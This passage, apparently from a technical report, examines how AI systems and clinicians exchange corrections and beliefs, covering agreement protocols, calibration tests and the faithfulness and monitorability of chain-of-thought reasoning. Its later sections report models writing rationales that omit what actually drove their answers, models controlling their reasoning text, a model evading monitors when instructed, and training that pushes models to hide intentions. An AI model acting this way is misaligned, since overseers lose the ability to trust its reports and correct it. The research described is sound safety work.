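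Suppose the system has stored the weight as 80 kg with confidence 0.9, and a nurse enters 60 kg. The system rejects the correction unless its documents include a reading of 60 kg from the new scale. If its confidence were 0.6, it would accept the nurse's figure at once, even if every document gave 80 kg. Cochinescu acknowledges this gap and notes that a hostile user could rewrite any weakly held belief. The rule also accepts any correction of a claim the system has not yet stored.

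The system stores an accepted correction with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold and so protects the correction from later challenges even if it is wrong. If the nurse's 60 kg was a typing error and the system accepted it, the system will now refuse the true weight unless a document supports it.

Cochinescu tested the rule with a very small model of half a billion parameters in 120 simulated conversations about 60 countries and their capitals. About half of the users' statements and corrections were deliberately false.

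| Corrections accepted | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| All that were scored | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 81 of 193 (42.0%) |
| Claim not yet stored | 93 of 93 | 62 of 62 |
| Claim already stored | 12 of 27 (44%) | 19 of 131 (15%) |

The top row overstates how well the rule accepts true corrections, because most of them concerned claims the system had not yet stored, which it accepted automatically. When a correction contradicted a stored belief, the system refused 85 per cent of the false corrections but also more than half of the true ones. The two acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points, but with so few cases the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 54. The gap also depends on the documents, because a true correction of a confident belief could succeed only if they confirmed it. They covered 34 of the 60 countries and were out of date for one. Cochinescu says that the gap is largely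 built into the rule.

The rule also depends on accurate confidence estimates. The small model gave one outdated capital with an average probability of 0.94 per token, and a high threshold protects errors like this from correction. Asking the model the same question eight more times and counting how often it repeated its answer predicted whether it was right better than token probability did. The next section covers how such estimates should change when two parties disagree.

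When the system gives way, it can say that it was wrong only if the log contains a matching change. All 42 changes that the system marked as acknowledged had such an entry, as the design guarantees. But the system displayed an admission in only 31 of those cases, and in 10 of the 31 it retracted an answer it had not given in that conversation. An admission can therefore match a real change in the store and still misdescribe what the system told the user.

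Refusals are a bigger problem, because the prototype logs them without telling the user. A clinician who types 60 kg and sees no objection will assume the weight has changed, while the record still supports 400 mg. A protocol should require the system to send its refusal as a message that gives the reason, and to keep both weights on record as an open conflict. The clinician can then supply the new reading or weigh the patient again.

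## Exchanging degrees of belief until the parties agree

When a clinician and a model disagree about a weight or a dose, each can give a probability for the claim in dispute and revise it after seeing the other's. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who know each other's probabilities must end up with the same one. Later researchers turned the theorem into protocols with far weaker assumptions, in which the parties send each other only numbers or recommended actions.

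### Aumann's theorem

Suppose a model and a clinician each estimate the probability that 400 mg will bring the drug in the patient's blood into the target range. The model, which has learned from thousands of patients, estimates 0.8, while the clinician, who has examined this patient, estimates 0.6.

Aumann assumed that both parties are honest Bayesians, meaning that they report what they believe and update it by the rules of probability on everything they learn. He also assumed that they share a common prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence they would have agreed on the probability of every possible state of the world. His third assumption was that their current probabilities, or posteriors, are common knowledge, so each party knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Under these assumptions, the two probabilities must be equal. Aaronson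 points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that this holds even if neither party knows what kind of evidence the other has.

The proof averages each party's probability over all the states of the world that remain possible given what is common knowledge. The model would report 0.8 in every one of these states, so the probability of success across the whole set is 0.8. The same reasoning gives 0.6 for the clinician. But both parties started from the same prior and are averaging over the same set, so the two probabilities must be equal.

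Real people disagree all the time, and Aaronson lists many possible reasons, such as distorting unwelcome evidence, reading the same sentence differently, or arguing for fun. A shared prior would remove several of these reasons, because it would cover how to read an ambiguous sentence and how to weigh a piece of evidence. Critics have therefore concentrated on the assumption of a common prior. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson defend it by asking what made two people's priors differ. If the cause was a teacher or a career, they argue, the two people had the same prior before that influence and differ only in experience. This argument does not work well for a language model, which before training has random parameters and no beliefs that a clinician could have shared.

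### How long the conversation takes

Aumann's theorem describes the agreement between the parties but not how they reach it. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis supplied a procedure. The parties take turns announcing their current probability, and each updates on the other's announcement. If the number of possible states is finite, the announcements eventually match.

Aaronson proved that agreement need not take very long. He had initially suspected that it did, and that this was why honest, rational people fail to agree. Two Bayesians with a common prior can bring their degrees of belief within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. For a fixed δ, halving the permitted gap multiplies this bound by about four. The bound stays the same if each message is a two-bit summary of the sender's probability.

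The amount of communication needed to reach agreement also doesn't depend on how much the parties know. This is surprising because two people who each hold n bits of information generally need to exchange about n bits to work out an answer that depends on all of it. Agreement takes less communication because the parties' estimates only have to match each other, not the facts. For example, two parties who ignored all their evidence and both assigned a probability of one half would agree without exchanging any messages.

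Calculating degrees of belief is a bigger obstacle than exchanging them. If 10,000 bits describe a state of the world, a Bayesian has to assign probabilities to 2^10,000 states. Aaronson shows how parties with limited computing power could imitate Bayesians closely enough that nobody could tell the difference, but the time required grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both at 0.1, that exponent is on the order of a billion, and he accepts that the procedure is impractical.

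### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does not assume that the parties share a prior or reason perfectly. The parties work through a long series of cases, such as one patient after another. In each case, the model gives its estimate first, and the two parties alternate until their estimates are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome. Each party only has to meet a calibration condition called conversation calibration.

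Take all the cases in which the clinician had just said 0.6 and the model then said 0.7. Among those cases, 400 mg must have worked 70 per cent of the time. The same must be true for every other pair of figures and for every round in which the model speaks. Let m(t,k) be the model's figure for case t in round k, h(t,k−1) the clinician's figure just before it, and y(t) the outcome, which is 1 if the dose worked and 0 if it didn't. The model is conversation-calibrated if, for every odd round k and all values v and v′:

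Σₜ 1[m(t,k) = v] · 1[h(t,k−1) = v′] · (m(t,k) − y(t)) = 0

The sum covers the cases whose conversation reached round k. Each bracket marked 1 equals one if the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise, so only cases with one particular pair of figures contribute, and their errors must cancel. The clinician must meet the same condition in even rounds.

This condition is much weaker than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation, whereas this condition only requires being right on average given the latest two figures. Collina and colleagues prove that such a Bayesian always meets the condition, however the other party behaves, up to errors that become negligible over many cases. Exact figures seldom recur, so their full definition groups the other party's figures into ranges and allows small errors.

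### Why disagreement improves accuracy

Suppose that in 100 cases the model estimated a 0.8 probability that the dose would work, and the clinician replied with 0.6. If the clinician is conversation-calibrated, the dose worked in 60 of those cases. Squared error, the square of the difference between an estimate and the outcome, shows which of them was more accurate.

| Figure | Error in the 60 successes | Error in the 40 failures | Average |
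|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Clinician, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The average squared error fell by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap between the two figures. The drop always equals the square of the gap because the latest speaker is calibrated, so their figure equals the share of successes in the group of cases. That share is the best single figure, and any other figure has an average squared error that is larger by the square of its distance from the share.

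In conversations where the parties have not yet agreed, the gap is at least ε and the error falls by at least ε² per round. As long as more than a fraction δ of all conversations are still going, the average error over all conversations therefore falls by at least ε²δ per round. This average starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so this can continue for at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

With ε = δ = 0.1, each round reduces the average error by at least 0.001, and the limit is 1,000 rounds. By then, at least 90 per cent of conversations have ended with the two figures within 0.1 of each other. This worst-case limit falls to 250 rounds if the model's first figures are at least as accurate as always saying one half, because the average error then starts at 0.25 or below. With a limited number of cases, the condition can hold only approximately, and Collina and colleagues prove a bound twice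 as high, 2,000 rounds.

The parties can finish sooner by exchanging recommendations. The clinician recommends 300 mg, the model recommends 400 mg, and they agree once each estimates that the other's choice is within ε of the best. The proof scores the outcomes of the chosen actions from 0 to 1. Each round of disagreement raises the average score by at least εδ, because the gain is the gap itself, not its square. This lowers the limit to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. The version for a limited number of cases adds one. Naming a treatment is also easier for a person than repeatedly producing probabilities.

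### What the guarantee costs

Collina and colleagues show how to turn any predictive model into one that is conversation-calibrated against any partner. Their method runs quickly but can need a great many cases. For numerical predictions, on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases are enough, which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. A hospital making 1,000 such decisions a day would take more than 2,700 years to reach that number. For recommendations, 1/(ε²δ²) is only 10,000 at the same values, but it must be multiplied by several other factors, including the fifth power of the number of possible actions. With two doses to choose from, that factor alone raises the number to 320,000. These numbers are certain to be enough, but real exchanges may need far fewer cases.

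The conversion also changes what a revision means. In the version for recommendations, the software consults the original model only in the first round. After that, it bases its estimates on the conversation so far and on how earlier cases turned out. If it recommends 400 mg, receives the reply "300 mg" and switches, the reason may be that 300 mg usually did better when earlier conversations went the same way. That is a sound reason to switch, but it doesn't involve a new assessment of this patient's kidneys.

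Checking calibration also requires knowing the outcomes. A blood test usually shows within days whether the dose worked. To check calibration on a question such as whether a hospital should change its dosing policy, someone first has to break it down into predictions that will turn out true or false.

### Agreeing on one half

Two parties can agree on a prediction without using everything they know between them. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the outcome is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about the outcome, so Alice and Bob both announce a probability of one half that the outcome is 1. They agree at once, but their announcements reveal nothing, because each would have said one half whichever bit they held. If they had shared their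 bits, they would have known the outcome for certain.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose there are only two blood types, equally common, and the clinician knows only the patient's type, while the model has access only to the type of the bag in storage. Both would give a probability of 0.5 that the types match, and repeating the exchange would not change either estimate. If the clinician instead reported that the patient is type A, the model could determine whether the bag matches.

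Agreement works much better if the outcome is the average of the two bits. If Alice holds a 1, she announces an estimate of 0.75, because the average is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, depending on Bob's bit. Bob can work out her bit from this estimate. If his own bit is 0, he announces 0.5, which tells Alice his bit. They have then shared everything they know by exchanging only their estimates.

Unlike in the two-bit example, each party here knows something useful on its own. The 2025 paper formalizes this with a weak-learning condition on three sets of prediction rules: those Alice can apply to her evidence, those Bob can apply to his, and those that use both. If some joint rule has a lower squared error than the best constant prediction, then one of Alice's rules or one of Bob's must also beat the constant, if only slightly. The condition must hold for every possible distribution of cases.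 The two-bit example violates it because a joint rule is always right, while neither party alone can improve on a constant prediction of one half.

The protocol in *Collaborative Prediction* also requires more of each party than calibration. For example, across the cases where Bob said 0.6 and Alice then said 0.7, none of Alice's rules may predict better than her 0.7. If both parties meet this requirement, the conversation reaches a round in which neither could use its own evidence to improve the figures more than slightly, even within a group of cases that all received the same figure. The weak-learning condition then implies that no joint rule could do so either. The final figures are at least as accurate as those in that round.

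Linear rules satisfy the condition. In such a rule, each measurement moves the prediction up or down in proportion to its size, whatever the other measurements are. Two Bayesians with a common prior who complete the protocol will do at least as well as the best linear rule on their combined evidence, with no further assumption about the world. For the two bits, though, the best linear rule is to predict one half every time, so the guarantee is of no use. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't ensure that they will detect a danger that arises only when a patient takes two particular medicines together.

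Repeated exchange is necessary even in the linear case. The paper constructs a problem in which no formula combining Alice's and Bob's separate best predictions matches the best joint rule. Weak learning is also necessary for this approach, because without it there are always cases in which neither party can improve the figures but a joint rule could.

### When the problem needs more communication

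Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* that parties who exchange recommendations until they agree may still earn as little as 2^(−CC/2) of what they could have earned. CC, the communication complexity, is the number of bits the parties would have to exchange under the best possible protocol to choose a good action.

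Their example extends the two-bit case. Alice and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 15 and have to name the sum modulo 16. A correct answer earns one point if it is 0 and slightly less otherwise. Knowing only their own number, each considers every answer equally likely, so both recommend 0 because it earns slightly more. Neither learns anything from the other's recommendation, and they will be right one time in 16. Telling each other their numbers would take 8 bits, and their chance of being right equals 2^(−8/2), or 1/16. With numbers up to 1,023, they would need 20 bits and would be right about one time in a thousand.

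Agreement can also be temporary. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob hold numbers from 1 to 100 that differ by at most one, and must decide whether the numbers are the same. Given the odds, "different" is the better guess for anyone whose number has two neighbours, while "the same" is better for anyone holding 1 or 100, which have only one. Suppose both hold 50. Both say "different", so each learns that the other doesn't hold 1 or 100. The next round rules out 2 and 99. They agree on the wrong answer for 49 rounds and switch to "the same" in the fiftieth. They could have settled the question with two bits, by each saying whether their number was odd or even.

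Bedaywi and colleagues define lasting agreement as the point after which nobody's recommendation can change. At that point, the parties earn at least 2^(−CC/2) when perfect play would earn 1, so the example with sums is close to the worst case. But reaching lasting agreement can take time proportional to the number of possible observations, which is longer than it would take to send the observations themselves. Aaronson's fast bound still holds because it concerns how soon the parties first agree.

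The paper also shows that weak learning implies a communication complexity that stays constant however many observations are possible. The 2025 protocol therefore pools information only on problems that a short conversation could have solved. For all such problems, Bedaywi and colleagues offer an algorithm that designs a protocol in advance. The algorithm sorts each party's possible observations into a limited number of groups, and the parties tell each other which groups their observations fall into. The resulting protocol comes close to the best achievable score. The number of bits exchanged doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it can grow exponentially with CC. They prove that any efficient method for reaching perfect decisions must have this exponential growth unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The designer also has to know the probability of every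 combination of observations, and the parties must share the same goal. A hospital rarely knows these probabilities, and a clinician may be unable to interpret groups chosen by an algorithm.

### Numbers without reasons

All the agreement protocols govern how far a party moves its estimate, but none records why it moved. Suppose the record shows that the model gave 0.8, the clinician gave 0.6 and the model then gave 0.65. A week later, someone finds that the ward's scale was faulty. The clinician's 0.6 may have depended on the patient's weight or on how the patient looked, and the record doesn't show which. Withdrawing the weight therefore changes neither party's estimate, because the record doesn't link the weight to them. In PXP, by contrast, even a REVISE tag comes with an explanation that a reader can inspect.

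Collina and colleagues leave reasons out on purpose. Some of a clinician's observations, such as a patient's mood or smell, are hard to put into a form a model can use, and the law may forbid sharing others. They also cite studies in which a model's explanations sometimes failed to help people or misled them. These are good reasons to exchange probabilities when the parties can't exchange evidence. When they can, as with the blood types, a single recorded claim is more useful than many probabilities and can be withdrawn later. A protocol could combine the two by attaching a degree of belief to each claim and having a party add a new claim whenever its degree of belief changes by more than a set amount.

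### The martingale test

A protocol that relies on rational updating needs a way to check for it, preferably before the outcomes are known. Aaronson uses a result of Robin Hanson's that provides one. A Bayesian's expected future belief always equals their current belief, which makes the sequence of beliefs a martingale. The clinician who now says 0.6 may expect to say 0.9 or 0.3 after tomorrow's blood test, but the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.6. If they averaged 0.7, the clinician would already have reason to say 0.7.

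Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 per cent. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, the result implies that she should expect his new estimate to average 90 per cent, whereas in ordinary life she might hope to move him only to 10 or 15. If she expected his evidence to keep his estimate lower, she would have to lower her own now.

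To test a model, an examiner records the probability it assigns to each of many claims, lets it reason further or read more evidence, and records the probabilities again. The first probability should not predict whether the second will be higher or lower. The made-up numbers below show three possible results.

| First figure | Average later figure, rational | Entrenched | Retreating |
|---|---|---|---|
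| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

In the entrenched column, the model becomes more confident in its initial view, as if it had interpreted every piece of evidence as support. In the last column, retreat, its probabilities move back towards one half, so either its initial probabilities were too extreme or it revises them too easily. Regressing the change in probability on the initial probability gives a slope of zero for the rational column, 0.4 for entrenchment and −0.5 for retreat.

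An examiner can use the test on questions that nobody can settle yet, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But a model can easily pass for the wrong reasons. One that never changes its mind passes perfectly, and so does one that always gives a probability of one half. If an examiner picks only claims on which the obvious first guess is wrong, even a perfect Bayesian will seem to back away from its first estimates. A fair test needs an ordinary mix of questions and a second check that the later estimates are closer to the truth.

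### Whether models and people qualify

Language models violate the assumptions of these protocols by revising their beliefs too little or too much. In Laban's simulated conversations, models often kept relying on mistaken assumptions, while sycophantic models defer too easily. Either habit breaks conversation calibration, because the model's updated confidence no longer matches how often it is right after that particular reply.

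Cochinescu's experiment allows a rough check of one system's calibration. The system accepted 186 corrections and stored each with a confidence of 0.85, but only 56 per cent were true. The size of this gap depends heavily on how often the simulated users lied. With honest users, nearly all the accepted corrections would have been true, and 0.85 would have been too low. No fixed confidence can be calibrated for both honest and dishonest users. A Bayesian would have updated more or less depending on how reliable each user had been.

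Software can correct for such habits from outside. Collina and colleagues make no assumptions about the model they convert, so their method could work with a badly calibrated language model, given enough cases with known outcomes. They also suggest that their framework could help explain why language models that debate each other converge and become more accurate, but their theorems cover only numbers and actions, not the ordinary language used in such debates.

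Calibrating the person in the exchange is harder. The theorems assume that the clinician is calibrated, so they cannot show that any clinician is. A clinician could not realistically keep track of calibration deliberately. With figures sorted into ten ranges, every round has 100 possible combinations of the model's last figure and the clinician's reply, and the clinician would have to be right on average in each. With two possible treatments there are only four combinations, which is another reason to exchange recommendations instead of figures.

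The evidence about people is discouraging, though mostly indirect. Aaronson observes that people who discuss a disagreement usually come away more convinced of what they already thought, which the martingale test would count as entrenchment. He also cites a survey in which 94 per cent of professors rated themselves better than their average colleague. Neither shows how a clinician responds when a model gives a probability of 0.8 on a question that will have a clear answer the next day. Regular feedback might well improve calibration in that setting.

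A hospital could find this out from its own records by collecting the cases in which the model's estimate was about 0.8 and the clinician's reply was about 0.6, then counting how often the dose worked. If it worked in 45 per cent of them, the software could pass on 0.45 instead of 0.6 and record both figures. The exchange would then meet the condition, at least for that pair of estimates, although the clinician's own belief would still be 0.6.

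## Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

The reasons a model writes down can differ from what produced its answer, just as a corrected figure on the record can differ from what the clinician believes. Suppose the chart contains a year-old note giving the usual dose as 400 mg. The model copies that figure, then cites the weight, the kidney result and the dosing rule as its reasons. Every claim it cites is true and a solver would accept the inference, but the record is wrong about why the model answered 400 mg.

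This does no harm until the clinician corrects the weight to 60 kg. The software then marks the old dose OUT and reruns the model, which again copies 400 mg from the note. A reviewer would check the scale, the laboratory report and the guideline and find no errors in them, but wouldn't know to check the note, because it isn't in the record.

Here, something causes the answer if changing it changes the answer. The record is faithful on this point if the answer changes with the weight and not with the note, and unfaithful if it changes with the note instead. The answer may also depend on both to some extent.

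Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways a chain of thought can fail to reflect the computation behind an answer. They argue that no single test detects all three.

| Failure | In the dosing case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes reasons for it | It copies 400 mg, then cites the weight | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
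| The model needs to write something to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation | It writes about the weight while working out something else | Delete or corrupt steps and see whether the answer changes |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | The choice of words stores an intermediate result | Reword the steps and see whether performance drops |

### Planting a hint

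Researchers ask the same question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the answer switches to match the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 with tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, and the chains of thought never mentioned them.

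In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so readers can't treat detail as a sign of accuracy.

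Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered the 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 per cent of those that contained a hint. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Someone choosing a model for a protocol would therefore have to test that model, since results for other models do little to predict its rate.

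Deciding whether a chain of thought "mentions" a hint also takes judgement. Young searched for telltale phrases and then had three language models assess the text. In related work, he applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invited sycophancy, agreement between methods was in places hardly better than chance. The choice of method could easily explain a difference between 60 and 65 per cent, but not the difference between 40 and 90.

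By a count of keywords, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time in their private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent in the answer shown to the user. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. A keyword count also includes passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Either way, a record built only from answers, like Mashayekhi's, would miss many of these mentions.

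In the dosing case, the old note and the calculation both give 400 mg, so an examiner applying the test first has to make them disagree, for instance by changing the note to 350 mg. Each version also needs several runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that many faithfulness tests treat a single run as conclusive, although a model can give different answers and explanations to identical input. Suppose the examiner runs each version 20 times, and the model answers 350 mg in 12 runs with the note and in none without it. The note then accounts for about 12 answers. If the reasoning mentions the note in three of those, the model is faithful about this hint 25 per cent of the time.

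The result applies only to deliberately planted influences, and it can depend heavily on the hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A correct old note is a helpful hint, so a model might well leave it out of its stated reasoning.

### Changing the written steps

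In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the chain of thought of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, then let the models answer. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. Chang and Chang take the cases where the answer stayed the same as a sign that models often write their reasoning after settling on an answer.

In the dosing case, the examiner could replace "5 × 80 = 400" with "5 × 80 = 450" and let the model finish. An answer of 450 mg would show that the written step affects the answer. An answer of 400 mg is harder to interpret, because the model may have copied the note or redone the multiplication without writing it down. Repeating the test without the note would help distinguish these explanations. An unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the written step, not that the step misdescribes the computation.

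*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) separates two properties that such tests can confuse. A step is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it can produce the answer alone. The method needs only a paying customer's ordinary access, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. The paper also cites a study from the same year in which corrupting a step had no effect after the first 70 to 85 per cent of the chain. If that holds generally, the last steps influence the answer least, although a hurried reader may look only at those.

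A further test comes from another paper titled *Position*, which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves. The examiner changes a factor presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implied. If the stated reasoning bases the dose on weight, the model should give 300 mg when the weight is changed to 60 kg. Unlike planted hints, which reveal causes that the record omits, this test reveals causes that the record wrongly includes. It is probably more useful for a hospital, because it takes only one or a few extra runs per record and directly checks whether the model will respond to a correction.

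Researchers can also look inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts faithfulness tests into contextual, parametric and mechanistic. Contextual tests change the text, as all the tests above do. Parametric tests change the model's parameters, for instance by making the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes. Mechanistic tests examine the computation itself. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites 2026 research that found that models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. That would fit the copied note, but such measurements need access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a commercial model does not have.

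The different families of test measure slightly different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that training models to do better on one faithfulness measure benefited other measures unevenly. Contextual and parametric faithfulness were related, but improving one did not help the other equally. Attempts to validate the tests against a known right answer also depend on particular tasks. A supplier's claim that its model is "90 per cent faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier names the test.

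Asking a model for its reasons can change its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking models for an explanation made them less accurate. An examiner should therefore test the model under the protocol's instructions, since a model that performs well in free conversation may behave differently when it has to fill in a record.

### Complete accounts and useful ones

Researchers often conflate whether written reasoning is a complete account of what produced the answer with whether it contains enough to catch a particular fault. Retraction needs a nearly complete account, because a program cannot follow a link that nobody recorded. Catching a fault takes much less. If the model writes "400 mg, which also matches last year's note", it has left out almost everything about how it reached the figure, but a pharmacist now knows to ask about the note.

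The evidence on the second question is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had one model predict how another would behave, with and without the second model's explanation of an earlier answer. Explanations made the predictions more accurate for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The results were similar when the predictor read the chain of thought instead. But even for the best models, about two-thirds of the errors remained, so the explanations left out or misdescribed much of what governed the models' behaviour.

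OpenAI studies the second question under the name monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, defines this as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually a second language model. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test:

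| Kind of test | What the monitor has to work out | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change influenced the answer | Did the old note affect the dose? |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Did it use the 5 mg per kg rule? |
| Outcome-property | Whether the result has some property that others can measure | Is the dose above the permitted maximum? |

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. OpenAI calls it g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the copied doses and clears 90 per cent of the calculated ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every dose catches all the copies but clears none of the calculated doses, so it scores zero.

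In these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did better than monitors that could see only a model's actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Monitors also did better when they could read the reasoning behind a model's answers to follow-up questions. This gives some support to dialogue rules like Hamblin's, which let a participant ask "why?" and require an answer.

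### Reasoning that the model has to write down

The design of standard language models gives a reason to expect useful evidence in the text. A model runs through a fixed sequence of layers once for each token it writes, which limits how many steps of computation can build on one another. To carry out a longer chain, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a task is hard enough, some of the reasoning must therefore pass through the text, where a monitor can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

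The argument is weakest for the dose calculation, which is where the dosing example relies on it. A model can multiply 5 by 80 without written steps, so it could write anything about the weight without affecting its answer. Checking 12 medicines for conflicts means comparing 66 pairs, and a model would be more likely to need written steps for that. The written reasoning for claim 5, that no other medicine conflicts, may therefore reflect how the model reached its answer more accurately than the reasoning for claim 4, the dose.

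Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing anything down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes this range as "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of such tasks, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold.

The limit on unwritten steps also depends on the model's design. According to press reports, Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes its next token. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might extend the technique until no readable steps remained.

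Finally, text that a model needs to reach its answer may not mean what it appears to mean. It might help the computation without describing it, or hide information in its wording. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that Astra can hide information this way. It also says the model doesn't seem able to conceal reasoning that a task requires.

### The fall in monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability at the scale then in use. In March 2026, it published the similarly reassuring *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But six months later, the system card for Astra reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

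Most of the decrease arises because Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed. It remained in two sets of tests, one of which very closely resembles the copied note. In health questions labelled "Patient Opinion", planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI describes as an independent-looking rationale.

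On the same questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than Sol's did. Across the whole suite, monitors that saw only answers and actions also did better on average with Astra than with Sol. This is encouraging for a protocol that records only visible claims. But OpenAI attributes some of the average improvement to monitor errors or flaws in the tests, and monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra.

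OpenAI also measured controllability, the ability of a model to follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. A typical instruction is to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words while solving a problem. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models complied at these rates:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
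| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can change how it writes its reasoning when instructed, and still solve the problem, could in principle write reasoning to suit a reader. High controllability does not show that the model does this without being asked. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that it is better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Part of the fall could be due to lower monitorability, although other tests that looked at the model's actions also suggested better behaviour. The company says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

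Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. Google DeepMind found Argon's controllability no higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro after allowing for length. Anthropic reported a slight increase in controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1 over an earlier version. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. These figures can't support a ranking, because the companies define and measure faithfulness differently and mostly test their own models. None of the three publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests.

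### When training rewards the record

A developer that wants better records may reward them in training, for example by giving the model full marks for a correct dose with a record that cites the patient's weight, the kidney test result and the dosing rule.

| How the model gets 400 mg | What it writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates it | Weight, kidney result and rule | Full |
| Copies the note | Weight, kidney result and rule | Full |
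| Copies the note | "Copied from last year's note" | Partial |

The first two rows receive the same reward, so this training doesn't favor calculating the dose over copying it. It discourages the response in the third row, which is the only one that accurately reports copying the dose. Over many rounds, the records would look better, but the model might still copy just as often.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that, in Davies and Bearman's summary, penalising particular content in a chain of thought creates pressure to hide bad intentions instead of changing the behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that its tests can detect simple models that researchers had deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. These tests are useful, but they may miss subtler cases that develop by accident.

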